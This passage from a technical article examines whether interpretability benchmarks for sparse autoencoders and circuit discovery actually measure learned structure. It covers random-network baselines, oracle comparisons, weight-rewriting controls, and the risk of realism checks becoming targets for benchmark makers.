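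The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they clearly do worse than the trained SAE on explained variance and causal editing. They nearly match it on sparse probing, but sparse probing depends only on when latents are active, and an SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its encoder. The relevant comparison is with the frozen encoder, which scored 0.65, three quarters of the way from chance to the trained SAE's score. An SAE therefore seems able to get much of its sparse probing score without learning when a latent should fire. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by luck.

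### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another approach leaves the SAE alone and randomises the network it is supposed to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
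|---|---|---|
| Trained | As released | As released |
| Re-randomised | Random, with each matrix's original mean and variance | As released in one variant, random in another |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | As released | New random vector each time a token occurs |

A language model wrote an explanation of what activates each of 100 latents from each SAE. It then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the latent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of these judgements was about the same for the trained and randomised versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the small Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers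 from random ones.

A random transformer still passes on which token it received, so a latent can respond reliably to a single word, and an explanation that names the word is accurate. But the score then reflects the text and the architecture and doesn't measure what training added.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the networks. For each latent, they calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

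$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, which suggests that later features depend less on particular words. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Entropy isn't enough by itself, however, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. A latent needs both a wide spread and an accurate explanation to count as evidence of something abstract.

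The study's results also depended on the choice of random network. On the standard SAE measures, the re-randomised models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, especially in the larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the norms of the weights, which grow or shrink during training. A researcher who compared a trained network only with its starting weights might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for one of learned structure.

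### Checking the scores against a perfect answer

If a score can reward the wrong thing, it may also fail to reward the right one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this by including an oracle, an artificial SAE that has the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench. Any sensible score should put the oracle first. Chanin compared it with 35 trained SAEs on versions of three scores from SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests:

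- Sparse probing, as before, tries to detect a feature from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for detecting one class and measures whether this harms detection of that class more than of related ones.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, removes the latents tied to the bias, and measures how much of it disappears.

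The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs agrees with their ranking by MCC, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The last column is a negative control that repeats the test with rarer features that an SAE of this size is unlikely to have learned, so a good score should show little agreement there.

| Score and number of latents used | Frequent features | Rare features |
|---|---|---|
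| Sparse probing, one feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | – |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing does well in both columns. With 500 latents, TPP would have looked acceptable if Chanin had tested only the frequent features, but the negative control shows that it tracks something other than the features the SAEs have learned. SCR has a reasonable correlation with 10 latents, its standard setting, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents both fell during training.

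The good result for sparse probing is compatible with the near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues found, because a metric can rank SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a fairly high score to an SAE with random parts. Chanin also found that sparse probing saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single frequent features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

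Circuit benchmarks could also use an oracle by scoring the planted circuit alongside the circuits that methods return, as Geng and colleagues did on InterpBench. If other circuits match or beat the planted one, as the circuits from EAP-IG did there, the score can't identify the correct circuit.

### Could activation variance reveal an SIIT circuit?

SIIT's strictness loss, which penalises any effect of components outside the circuit, may leave most of those components with the same activation on every input. If so, researchers could rank components by how much their activations vary and find the circuit without examining the output or any connection.

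In an invented example, a model has three components in its circuit, with variances of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.08, and five outside it, with variances of 0.10, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Pairing each inside component with each outside one gives 15 pairs. The inside component has the higher variance in 14 of them, so ranking the components by variance gives an AUROC of 14/15, or 0.93.

Part of this success would be legitimate. A component that never varies carries no information about the input, in a natural or planted network, so a method is right to leave it out. The artefact would be that every component outside the circuit is constant. In a language model, many components outside the circuit vary because they serve other tasks or act as spares, so the same ranking would be of little use.

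But the strictness loss doesn't require outside components to be constant. A component may vary as long as later components ignore it, for instance because it writes in a direction that none of them reads. Small effects can also survive when the network is confident. If the right answer's lead over its rival falls from 10 to 9, the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.0001, so training has almost no reason to remove the variation. Suppose some of the five outside components, starting with the most variable, vary more than anything in the circuit but have no effect:

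| Outside components that vary but are ignored | AUROC of the variance ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 |

With three such components, the ranking is worse than chance. Whether variance can identify SIIT circuits therefore depends on which solution training usually finds, and that solution can only be determined by measurement.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest data come from Gupta and colleagues, who examined the outside components with large effects under zero ablation. As an example of a component with low norm and variance, they give an attention head in the last layer of Case 3, with a norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. If 0.55 is a standard deviation across inputs, the head's norm varies by about 36%, which is far from constant. An MLP layer in Case 11, which they call an exception, has nearly the same spread (1.33 ± 0.55).

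These figures don't show whether a variance ranking would work, because that depends on how much the components inside the circuits vary. Researchers could easily test this by running each released model on its own task, ranking its components by variance and calculating the AUROC. Published scores are for connections, so to compare the result with them, researchers could score each connection by the smaller variance of the two components it joins.

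### Controls

The simplest control is to report trivial baselines next to every method. Baselines for circuit discovery could include activation variance, weight norm, layer number and a random order. If ACDC had an AUROC of 0.98 on a set of models and variance had 0.95, most of ACDC's score could be unrelated to tracing a mechanism. The 0.03 gap would be a better summary than 0.98. Researchers could also use Chanin's negative control and score a method against the wrong ground truth, such as the circuit of another benchmark model with the same architecture. A method that still scores well is probably detecting features that planted circuits share.

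A second approach is to destroy the mechanism and see whether the method still reports one. The ways of doing this preserve different statistics, which helps to identify what a method depends on:

| Change to each weight matrix | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new random weights with the same mean and variance | Approximate norm | Individual values, spectrum, mechanism |
| Shuffle the entries | Norm, histogram of weights | Usually the spectrum, mechanism |
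| Apply a different random rotation on each side | Norm, spectrum | Histogram, mechanism |

If a method's output survives shuffling but not new random weights, for example, it probably depends on the histogram.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gives an example of this kind of control. Other researchers had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify a small network's training task from its weights. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text and asked which dataset each had been trained on. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Ahmed also tried a version with its outputs reordered and another with the entries of every array shuffled.

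| Version | Classifier's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.36% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82.37% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights shuffled | 7.78% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

Claude still gave the right name after the classifier had been destroyed, so the name is weak evidence that Claude had understood the weights. In the reordered version, Claude correctly found that four outputs formed a group, which were the vehicles in their new positions. But it named the classes as if they were still in CIFAR-10's usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It had read the grouping from the weights and apparently filled in the names from memory. Ahmed ran each of these controls only once, so they show that this failure can happen but not how often.

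The opposite control keeps the function and changes the statistics. A method that finds mechanisms should return an equivalent circuit after any of these rewrites:

- **Reordering neurons.** Researchers can put the neurons of an MLP layer in a different order, along with their input and output weights, in any transformer. This catches methods that depend on a compiler's fixed ordering.
- **Rotating the residual stream.** Any rotation works in a network without normalisation layers, or with RMSNorm once its learned scale is part of the weights. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so only rotations that preserve this average are safe. Rotation catches methods that look at single coordinates.
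- **Rescaling paired weights.** Researchers can scale a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias up and its output weights down by the same factor, and treat query and key weights likewise. This catches methods that rely on weight norms.

None of these rewrites would reveal the flaw in a variance ranking, because they leave the variance of each component's output unchanged. In a network without normalisation, researchers can reveal it by adding a coordinate to the residual stream that no component reads and having the outside components write varying values to it. The network's answers stay exactly the same, but the AUROC of the variance ranking in the invented example above could fall from 0.93 to 0. ACDC's results should hardly change, because swapping what a component writes to an unread coordinate has no effect.

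When the method is itself a trained network, a lower score after a rewrite may only mean that the rewritten weights are unlike its training data. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, for example, would probably fail on rotated Tracr weights simply because it wasn't trained on any. Retraining it on randomly rewritten networks would show whether it can recover programs from properties that the rewrites don't change. The same applies to the predictor that Tan and colleagues trained on planted circuits.

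All these controls test for artefacts that somebody has already thought of. A classifier trained to distinguish benchmark networks from natural ones can reveal others. Researchers would train both kinds of network on the same tasks with the same settings, give the classifier a wide range of weight and activation statistics, and test it on tasks it had not seen. If it does better than chance, the statistics it relies on are candidate artefacts.

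A classifier that uses weight and activation statistics to distinguish trained networks from hand-built or compiled ones needs many networks. With 20 of each kind in the test set, guessing would often give an accuracy between 35% and 65%, so only a large difference would be detectable. If the classifier succeeds, it shows only that the two kinds differ. Researchers would still have to change the property that differs and rerun the discovery method to find out whether the method's score depends on it. If the classifier fails, the result is evidence only about the statistics it received.

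### When a realism check becomes a target

Once a realism check is published, the makers of the next benchmark know what to match and can improve their result without making the network more realistic in any other respect. For instance, rotating a Tracr network's residual stream would probably bring its weight histogram much closer to a trained network's, but its attention patterns and weight spectra would stay as unusual as before. A rewrite like this, which is useful as a control, can therefore also help a network pass a check.

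Makers can select for a natural-looking histogram without intending to deceive anyone, for example by training several versions of a network and releasing the one with the most natural histogram. This selects only for the histogram. The same would happen if they added the check to the training loss, because a penalty on the difference between two histograms creates no pressure to change how much the components outside a circuit vary.

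SynthSAEBench shows the difference between matching a statistic and predicting one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the average length of their activation vectors to 28, with a standard deviation of 5, to match one layer of Pythia-160m, so the agreement on length is no evidence that the vectors are realistic in other ways. The benchmark also reproduces patterns they did not set directly, which is stronger evidence. For example, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct activations well but learn poor features, as they do when trained on language models. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

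Benchmark makers could decide in advance which checks to hold back until the networks are finished. They might use weight histograms and responses to ACDC during development, and save spectra and activation variance for one final comparison. If the networks fail that comparison and the makers revise them, the revised networks need a new check.
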